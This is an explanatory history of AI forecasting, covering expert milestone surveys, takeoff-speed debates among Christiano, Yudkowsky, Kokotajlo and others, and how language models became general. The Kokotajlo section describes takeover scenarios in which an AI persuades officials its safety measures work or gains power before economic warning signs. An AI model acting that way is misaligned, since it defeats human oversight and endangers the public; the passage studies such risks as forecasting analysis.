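| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 5.6 | 2022 | No clear demonstration |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators | 8.2 | 2024 | No clear demonstration |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 8.4 | 2024 | No clear demonstration |
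| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 9.6 | 2026 | Met by 2023 |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 11 | 2027 | Partly met, on a few routes |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets | 11.8 | 2028 | Met in April 2026 |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 33 | 2049 | No clear demonstration |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | 2050 | Met in November 2025 |
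| Do publishable mathematical research | 43.4 | 2059 | Met in October 2026, on most readings |

The lack of a clear demonstration does not mean a milestone is impossible. Angry Birds has probably been feasible for years, but laboratories that can build frontier models have little reason to work on it. The best-seller milestone requires only that the writing be good enough for the list, so a machine could meet it without anyone finding out. The telephone banking milestone also requires that the machine not annoy customers more than human operators do. The drop in customer ratings in Alibaba's experiment illustrates how demanding that condition is.

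Three of the four milestones graded as met are fairly easy to date. Alexander dated the essay milestone to 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the top human score was 90. In April 2026 a two-legged robot from the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in just over 50 minutes. Its average pace was about 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than any human has run that distance.

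### Mathematical research, 33 years early

The remaining milestone needs more care because it has three conditions. The system must prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, do so "routinely and autonomously", and come up with the theorems itself.

In October 2025 AI was still well short of this. That month an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Four months later, eleven mathematicians set a test called First Proof, with ten unpublished problems from their own research. OpenAI's system solved five, according to *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026). In May an internal OpenAI model settled a question about distances between points that Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Ten more results followed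 in August. By then many mathematicians were describing a "phase transition" in what AI could do, Quanta Magazine reported.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. OpenAI's agents found the proof about 88 hours after launch.

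Credit for the result is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for almost a year, making heavy use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's sessions and didn't get an answer to that question. If it had, the model worked less autonomously than it appears.

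Stronger evidence came on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that, by OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

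The most important paper in the release proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. It says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that, "in a sense, the vast majority of consequences" of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker version (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

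The proof of the full hypothesis in November is more famous but is weaker evidence on this milestone, because a person helped to find it. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof would also be hard for a journal to print. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

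The October release therefore meets the conditions of routine, autonomous and publishable work. The condition that the system must come up with its own theorems is harder to judge. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had already stated, and it made progress on about 9% of them. But the model had to invent intermediate results. Its paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, depends on two other new theorems from the same release. On balance the milestone looks met, 33 years before the median forecast, but a strict reader could reasonably disagree.

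### Counting the pairs

Comparing the milestones in pairs tests the predicted order separately from the predicted dates. Ten milestones make 45 pairs. A pair is in the predicted order if the milestone with the earlier forecast came first, and reversed if the other did. If neither has clearly happened, the pair is undecided.

Machines have met four of the milestones, which settles the order of 30 pairs. The table lists the four in the order machines met them, and each row counts only pairs not counted in an earlier row.

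| Milestone met | Pairs reversed | Pairs in the predicted order |
|---|---|---|
| High-school essay (2023) | 4 | 5 |
| Putnam competition (2025) | 7 | 1 |
| 5 km race (April 2026) | 5 | 2 |
| Mathematical research (October 2026) | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 8 |

The essay, for instance, came before Angry Birds, laundry, telephone banking and LEGO, which researchers had expected first. The other 15 pairs are undecided because both milestones in each pair are among the six without a clear demonstration.

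The predicted order was wrong for 22 of the 30 decided pairs, or 73%. Random guessing would get half wrong on average. The result does not depend much on the doubtful gradings. If mathematical research is graded as unmet, 16 of 24 pairs are reversed. If machines had matched telephone banking operators in 2024, as predicted, the figure would be 21 of 35.

However, the two mathematical milestones account for 13 of the 22 reversals, so the count makes a few surprises look like many. The percentage also depends on which ten of the 32 tasks were chosen. The count is good evidence that researchers badly misjudged where mathematics belonged in the order, but weaker evidence about their judgment in general.

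### Earlier gradings and later surveys

The same forecasts looked much better in 2023, when Alexander graded all 32 tasks. He found that six had come earlier than expected and six later, and that only Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range. He called their accuracy "mind-boggling", partly because they had apparently dated the high-school essay to exactly 2023. That date depends on which median one uses, and Grace and colleagues, who combined both forms of the question, give a median of 2026.

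Another scoring, from February 2023, was also mildly favourable. It gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to every question earns 0.25. It also found that AI had advanced faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly than expected in games and robotics.

Alexander lost his admiration when he looked at the 2022 survey. AI had already done nine of the tasks by then, or did them within months, but the new respondents predicted later dates for all nine. For example, they expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. Alexander suspects that experts tend to say a hard-sounding problem is the same number of years away whenever they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later.

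The 2022 respondents predicted the order better, though. On Alexander's figures, they expected mathematical research earlier, in 2037 rather than 2066, and the Putnam in 2027 rather than 2051. They expected laundry later, in 2027 rather than 2021. Repeating the pair count with his figures, without trucks, which he did not cover, gives 26 decided pairs. Of these, 17 were reversed in the 2016 forecasts, compared with 11 reversed and four tied in the 2022 forecasts.

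The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, and it followed the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues compare its headline forecasts with the earlier ones:

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
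| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving by only one year in the previous six. Yet the dates for many of the jobs and tasks that HLMI would have to do moved later. Truck driving, retail sales and surgery all had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, as did most of the tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the two surveys.

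The 2023 survey added a question about when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, without further human input. The median answer was later than the median for HLMI, so respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task before machines could solve such a problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof arrived less than three years after the survey.

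### What the reversals have in common

The milestones that arrived early mostly involve text or formal reasoning, and those that are late mostly involve physical work. The robot race is an exception. It is physical, but a robot can run on a prepared course without picking anything up. Laundry and LEGO require a machine to handle objects that are soft, small or differently shaped each time, which was one of Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. The obstacle may therefore be handling objects more than physical work in general.

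The use of text doesn't fully explain which milestones AI has reached, either. Telephone banking and popular fiction also consist of words, but neither milestone has been clearly demonstrated. Success in both depends on how people react, which is slow and expensive to measure, whereas a computer can check a formal proof without human input.

The researchers seem to have ranked tasks largely by how hard people find them. They put folding laundry, which almost anyone can do, near the start of their list and winning the Putnam, which very few people can do, near the end. The roboticist Hans Moravec had warned against this in 1988, observing that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

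In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, AI researchers still expected work like their own to be automated late. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs, followed by scientists.

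## 2018 to 2022: the dispute over whether economic upheaval would precede powerful AI

Many people who forecast the risks of AI thought AI research was the job whose automation mattered most, because machines that did it could speed up AI progress. But they never agreed on how much the rest of the economy would change first.

"Takeoff" meant the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence. The term could refer to a rapid change in what AI systems can do (a capability takeoff) or in what they do to the world (an impact takeoff). Much of the dispute was about how far apart in time the two would be.

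### Christiano's two doublings

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in his essay "Takeoff Speeds" that economic upheaval would come before powerful AI. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, a path he called a slow takeoff. He defended the prediction in a written debate three years later (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

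Output grows by 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19%, a year if it doubles in four years, and by 100% if it doubles in one. Christiano put world growth in 2021 at 3% to 4%, which doubles output every 18 to 23 years. A "slow" takeoff would therefore involve growth about five times as fast as normal. He also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41% a year).

He argued that a crude version of something is usually easier to build than a good one, so somebody will build slightly worse AI before anyone builds overwhelmingly powerful AI. The slightly worse AI would be nearly as valuable, and investors would fund it as soon as it was profitable. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, another could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train an AI that could only transform it, and made enormous profits in those six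 months. Overwhelmingly powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already radically changed.

Christiano's prediction depends on weaker AI systems arriving before powerful ones, which is hard to dispute, and on their having nearly as much impact, which is more doubtful because impact can jump when a technology crosses a threshold. Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were an exception. He thought the best argument against him was that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains but very different effects on the world. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will select AI systems for it. His prediction also requires firms to adopt AI within a few years, and widely enough to show up in world output.

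Christiano was forecasting output, not employment. Output could double without anyone losing a job if machines added to what people produced.

### How a slow takeoff could look sudden

The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raised a different problem, that AI could improve steadily but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it became overwhelming.

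Christiano replied with an arithmetic example in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table works through it, holding human output at 100 for simplicity.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
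| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. It also almost doubles over the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, so this path narrowly counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced half as much as people. Total output would have risen only about 50% over the previous four years, so the path would count as fast.

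A fairly small difference in AI's growth rate therefore decides which label applies. Even on the slow path, AI adds 2% to output in the first year and 7% in the second, so anyone waiting for extraordinary growth would get only about two years' notice before the doubling year began.

In the same reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He put nearly all of that probability on paths close to the boundary between slow and fast, and less than 10% on an abrupt jump. He thought AI output was already more than tripling each year, but he expected takeoff to be slowed because people and AI produce more together than separately, new computers take time to build, and investment cannot keep growing so quickly. But he also thought companies might put most of their AI labour into AI research, in which case progress could accelerate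 once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

He also thought the answer might depend on how one values AI research relative to other work, which is awkward for a definition meant to settle disagreements. Tom Davidson later built a more detailed takeoff model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, based on the computing power needed to train AGI.

### Drexler's services and Hanson's slow automation

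K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came closest to the common expectation that narrow AI would arrive first. The White House's science council had doubted that anyone could extend a narrow application into a general system. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that nobody would need to, because enough task-focused systems working together could do whatever a general system could.

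He called this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Companies already sold AI as separate services, such as translation and speech recognition, and they would go on automating tasks one by one. AI research also consists of tasks, such as searching for better network designs, so machines would gradually take over those too. Eventually a customer could ask for a service that didn't exist yet, and automated developers would interpret the request, ask for clarification, then build and test the new system. A collection of systems that can produce any service on request has general ability, even if no single system in it does. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop that January, Drexler (2019) wrote that the C in CAIS "does the work" of the G in AGI.

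Drexler expected useful AI services to come before general ability, as the 2010s forecasts had. But general ability might not take decades to follow, because each research task that machines took over would speed up the automation of the rest. He recommended watching the automation of AI research as a leading indicator. He also expected advanced services to exist before anyone built a single superintelligent agent with goals of its own.

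Drexler's argument was vulnerable because it assumed that combining specialised systems would remain the easiest way to get broad ability. A month after his report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his review four years later, said that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas language models showed that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complex to build than a set of services. General agents also looked easier to build than he had thought.

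He still considered his model a good description of how people develop and use AI, since developers adapt general models to particular tasks. In that version, though, developers build the general model first and specialise it afterwards.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also expected AI to consist of many tools, none of them fully general, but he expected it to develop much more slowly. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with the forecasting group AI Impacts, he said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He distrusted the 40- and 50-year forecasts that researchers gave in surveys, partly because their dates for job losses were inconsistent with their dates for machines' abilities.

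Much of Hanson's case depends on how "lumpy" progress is. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If a single breakthrough could produce it at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 every year, which he thought high enough to justify preparing now. If it requires many small advances, it will take 200 years, give or take 10%, and the chance next year is negligible. Hanson argued that the second case was much closer to reality, because most innovation consists of small improvements and the most cited papers in every academic field receive only a small share of citations. He therefore expected concrete signs of trouble to appear while there was still time to respond.

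Citations are weak evidence here because they measure how researchers distribute credit, and a series of small advances can still push a system past the point where it becomes useful. Hanson also regarded experienced AI researchers as the most reliable judges of how close AI was, but their forecasts about mathematics give some reason to doubt their judgment.

Hanson suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of AI progress, and had already begun to do so. In the blog post *Automation*, he reasoned that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so an approaching automation revolution should already be visible. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for signs of one in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019.

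Hanson and Scholl found no recent revolution in automation, and jobs that became more automated had no predictable change in pay or employment. Hanson reported in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that 25 mundane job features, such as whether equipment sets the pace of work, together predicted more than half of the variation in automation. Two measures that other groups had designed to forecast automation added nothing once he and Scholl controlled for those features. Coelli and Borland had found much the same with Frey and Osborne's scores.

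The study is good evidence that nothing unusual had happened to American jobs by 2019. Scholl and Hanson also concluded that workers would have little to fear from a revolution, but their data cannot support that, because a revolution would break with the pattern they measured. Changes in jobs are a useful measure of AI progress only if employers adopt new capabilities soon after they appear.

### Yudkowsky's reply: ordinary growth until the end

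Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been arguing against gradual forecasts for years. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute back to a 2008 debate with Hanson, who compared AI's arrival to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no agreed fire alarm for AGI. In the 2021 debate, he told Christiano that he expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

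One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that small technical differences can have enormous effects. If each splitting atom in a nuclear reactor triggers 0.999 more on average, the reaction dies out, but if it triggers 1.001, the reaction keeps growing. He thought AI that improves itself might have a similar threshold. He also suggested that nobody had built 95% of Bitcoin a year early and handled a tenth as many transactions. The reactor shows how thresholds work, but it doesn't show that AI has one. Bitcoin is a poor example, because people want a currency that others already use, so a slightly worse rival may get almost no business.

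He also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. It might come from a neglected part of the field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane came from a tiny part of transport research. In that case, even enormous investment in AI would not guarantee that someone had already sold a weaker version.

His third reason, the most relevant to jobs, was that law and bureaucracy would limit how much AI could add to output. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time went on bureaucracy. He saw similar bottlenecks in housing, aviation and medicine. An AI that could build houses would add nothing to output in places where building them was illegal. Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to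 build.

Unlike the reactor analogy, the argument about regulation works even if AI improves smoothly, because capable systems could exist for years while laws and institutions kept them from changing the economy much. The argument applies less to work that doesn't require permission, and Yudkowsky himself thought a large jump in income was most likely in lightly regulated areas such as coding assistants and AI companions.

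The two men tried to find something to bet on. Christiano predicted that annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. Over the longer term, he expected AI to double the speed of AI research as a whole, then perhaps double it again after six months, and again after another three. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

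Yudkowsky replied that neither five years of stagnation nor a sudden leap in Codex would greatly surprise him. He agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, but he offered no comparable early sign of his own. Christiano fairly objected that someone who makes no forecasts in advance cannot later claim that events proved him right. Rapid growth would count against Yudkowsky's view, but ordinary growth is only weak evidence for it, since Hanson and many others expected ordinary growth too.

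### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that economic growth could come too late to serve as a warning even without a sudden jump in AI capability. He thought the date that mattered was the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come years before any visible catastrophe.

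He reasoned that AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but that the two might depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays. The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. Replacing millions of workers requires AI that is cheaper than they are, while a single system costing $1 million a day might be enough to direct a political faction. Faster growth also requires companies to design products, test them and build factories, which could take longer than seizing power, as Hernán Cortés did in Mexico in only two years.

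In several of Kokotajlo's nine scenarios, no machine seizes power. An AI might only have to persuade officials that its safety measures worked, especially if respected people already thought so. A company that dismissed the risks might use AI to win the argument, or persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on a response. Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market. Research tools might improve so quickly that a dangerous one appeared before earlier ones affected economic growth.

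Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet on his reading of the data world output was still on its ancient trend. Growth picked up only around 1850. A reader commenting on a forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected that growth was already high by historical standards in 1700. Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because growth first looked unusual then, and that the point of no return had already passed. Estimates of world output that far back are too rough to settle the matter, and he warned against relying heavily on the analogy.

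The argument supports not relying on economic growth as a warning sign better than it supports predicting that danger will come first. Each additional scenario makes it more likely that at least one will happen, but someone could list just as many ways for AI to enrich the world before becoming dangerous. Kokotajlo acknowledged this, and accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerated.

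He proposed judging the speed of takeoff by conditions just before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures had given people a chance to learn, how worried people were and how many projects were near the frontier. By that standard, a takeoff could be slow even if economic output had barely changed. Profitable AI products and visible research progress might alarm everyone while the technology was still spreading too slowly to affect world economic growth.

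### Karnofsky's truck drivers

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo argued mainly about economic output, while Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, wrote about jobs. In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, he argued that world-changing AI could arrive soon after mass unemployment, or even before it. People tended to treat mass unemployment as a near-term problem and world-changing AI as a distant one.

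He asked readers to imagine that AI made truck drivers unnecessary. More than 3 million Americans would need new work, and he expected them to find it, since unemployment was about the same as 50 years earlier despite constant automation. They would stay unemployed for good only if AI outperformed them at essentially every task that anyone would pay for, including caring for people who want human company, doing intricate manual work and interviewing neighbours to collect information. Such jobs might even pay well, because automation elsewhere would make society richer.

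AI that automates science might not need all of those abilities. Karnofsky called such AI PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). It would have to do what successful scientists and engineers do, but it might not have to match people at certain kinds of physical and social work. He saw a "solid chance" that PASTA would come before AI that made less skilled workers unemployable. He suspected that people who expected the opposite were assuming that what is easy or hard for humans is also easy or hard for machines. The 2016 survey's respondents seem to have made the same mistake.

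The truck-driver example holds up well as an argument about mass unemployment. As with customer service, even losing the whole occupation would have a limited effect on national unemployment. If 3 million drivers never found work again, the US rate would rise by slightly less than two percentage points.

But smaller losses can occur without meeting Karnofsky's condition. A 58-year-old driver who loses his job to a machine may find that the remaining jobs are far away, require qualifications he lacks, or pay too little to be worth taking. Machines with narrow abilities can therefore harm particular groups, as industrial robots did in some areas, even if lasting unemployment across the economy would require far more capable ones.

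How soon PASTA could arrive depends on how much of science is physical work. Human technicians could run experiments for an AI that could not do them itself, which would create jobs but might limit the speed of research.

### What each view predicted

The table below compares the forecasters' predictions for the first years of capable AI systems. Where someone made no clear forecast about jobs or output, it doesn't assign them one.

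| Forecaster | World output | Jobs | What people would see before the most powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Accelerates over several years, more likely than not doubling in four before it doubles in one | No specific forecast | Steadily more useful products and rapidly rising investment |
| Drexler | No specific forecast | Machines take over tasks step by step, including those of AI research | A widening range of specialised services |
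| Hanson | Changes gradually | Automation continues much as before, and job data show any acceleration early | Concrete problems, with time to respond |
| Yudkowsky | Stays on trend until the end | No specific forecast, but regulation blocks much of AI's economic effect | Impressive prototypes and perhaps a few very profitable products |
| Kokotajlo | May stay on trend until after the point of no return | Mass automation may wait until AI is cheaper than people | Possibly alarm and smaller failures, but not necessarily faster growth |
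| Karnofsky | Rises explosively once AI automates science | Most displaced workers find other jobs | AI that automates science, possibly before lasting mass unemployment |

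## 2018 to 2026: how AI systems became general and how much paid work they can do

The language models that weakened Drexler's argument got their range of abilities from one training task, predicting text. OpenAI and its rivals developed this method from 2018 onwards.

### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a stage of training called pretraining, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely.

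Predicting text well requires many other skills. A model has to subtract to continue the sentence "She paid for a $14 book with a $20 note, so her change was", and translate to predict the second half of a bilingual web page. In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit inside it tracked whether a review was favourable. Nobody had labelled the reviews as favourable or unfavourable, a step that a firm sorting complaints would normally have needed.

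OpenAI trained its first GPT model, released in June 2018, on about 7,000 unpublished books, but the model needed further training for each task. It trained GPT-2, released in February 2019, on 8 million web pages, and this model could attempt some tasks without further training. For example, because "TL;DR" usually comes before a summary on the web, adding it to the end of an article prompted GPT-2 to write one, though its summaries were poor.

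The case for building something much larger came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured each model's loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. When neither data nor computing power ran short, the loss followed a power law:

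L(N) = (N_c / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Making a model ten times larger cuts its loss by 16%, because 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. Similar laws held for data and computing power. A company could therefore train a series of small models and estimate how well a far more expensive one would predict text before paying to train it. OpenAI later said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

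In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that companies had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. They fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. DeepMind's Chinchilla was a quarter the size of an earlier model from the company and was trained on more than four times as much text. It performed better with about the same amount of computation.

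Scaling laws predict loss, but useful abilities can improve much less smoothly. When given examples, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version with 13 billion was right only about half the time. Part of the jump comes from the scoring, because an answer with one wrong digit counts as entirely wrong.

GPT-3 could attempt many tasks from a prompt alone, but it was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might list similar requests instead.

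OpenAI dealt with this in early 2022 with InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a range of requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used the second model's scores as a reward to train the first model to produce higher-scoring answers, a method known as reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

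ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained in much the same way. GPT-4, released in March 2023, accepted images as well as text. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, compared with about the bottom 10% for its predecessor, but a later reanalysis ranked GPT-4 lower.

Reinforcement learning also works without human raters when a computer can check the answer. OpenAI used it to train o1, a model from September 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a model's score on a hard American high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm,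 as in choosing a research direction.

### Why one general system was cheaper than thousands of narrow ones

Pretraining needed no labels and used text that reporters, programmers and Wikipedia editors had already written for their own purposes. AI companies collected much of it from the web at little cost, although some copyright owners later sued.

Companies could also spread the cost of training a general model over all its uses. O\*NET lists roughly 19,000 work tasks. If a custom system for each task cost $100,000 in labelled data and engineering, covering them all would cost about $1.9 billion. Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. GPT-4 could not do all those tasks, but customers did not have to pay for a new system to find out which ones it could do. Teaching a model to follow instructions added little to the training cost. For the largest InstructGPT model,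 it took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

Skills also transferred between tasks. In 2021 Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google trained a language model on instructions for more than 60 language datasets, then tested it on types of task left out of the training. It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both worked from instructions alone. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in other languages, even though almost all its instruction training was in English. A company that built a separate translator, summariser and complaint sorter would not have benefited from this transfer.

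Robotics lacked all three advantages. The web has many pictures of folded shirts but hardly any records of the forces and joint movements needed to fold one. Google researchers took 17 months and 13 robots to collect 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, a robot controller they described in 2022. Data from one robot is also less useful for another with different arms or sensors. RT-1's 2023 successor, RT-2, was built on a model trained on web text and images. It could follow instructions about objects absent from its robot data, but it did not learn new movements from the web. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and argued that robots had no comparable training data.

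Despite the lack of data, robots can perform an estimated three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). But they are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Each year over the past half-century, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do the year before. Language models have progressed much faster on office work.

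### Office tasks judged by professionals

GDPval, an OpenAI test, covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into its 1,320 tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

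To score a model, other professionals in the same occupation compare its work with a human expert's without being told which is which. They did this for 220 of the tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. In the first results, from September 2025, graders rated the best model's work, that of Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Three months later OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) judged that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them.

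These scores are good evidence about the quality of finished documents, because the graders were specialists and the comparisons were mostly blind. They are weaker evidence about whole jobs, because Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depended on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge, and models did worse when the request gave them less context. Graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a small lead may not reflect a meaningful difference in quality.

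### Longer and longer software tasks

METR measures capability by how long a task would take a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, took a few seconds, and the longest took 30 hours. People with relevant skills made more than 800 timed attempts, and METR's software scored AI models' attempts at the same tasks.

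Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function that Frey and Osborne used to turn their scores into probabilities. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model works, and most models finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

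| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

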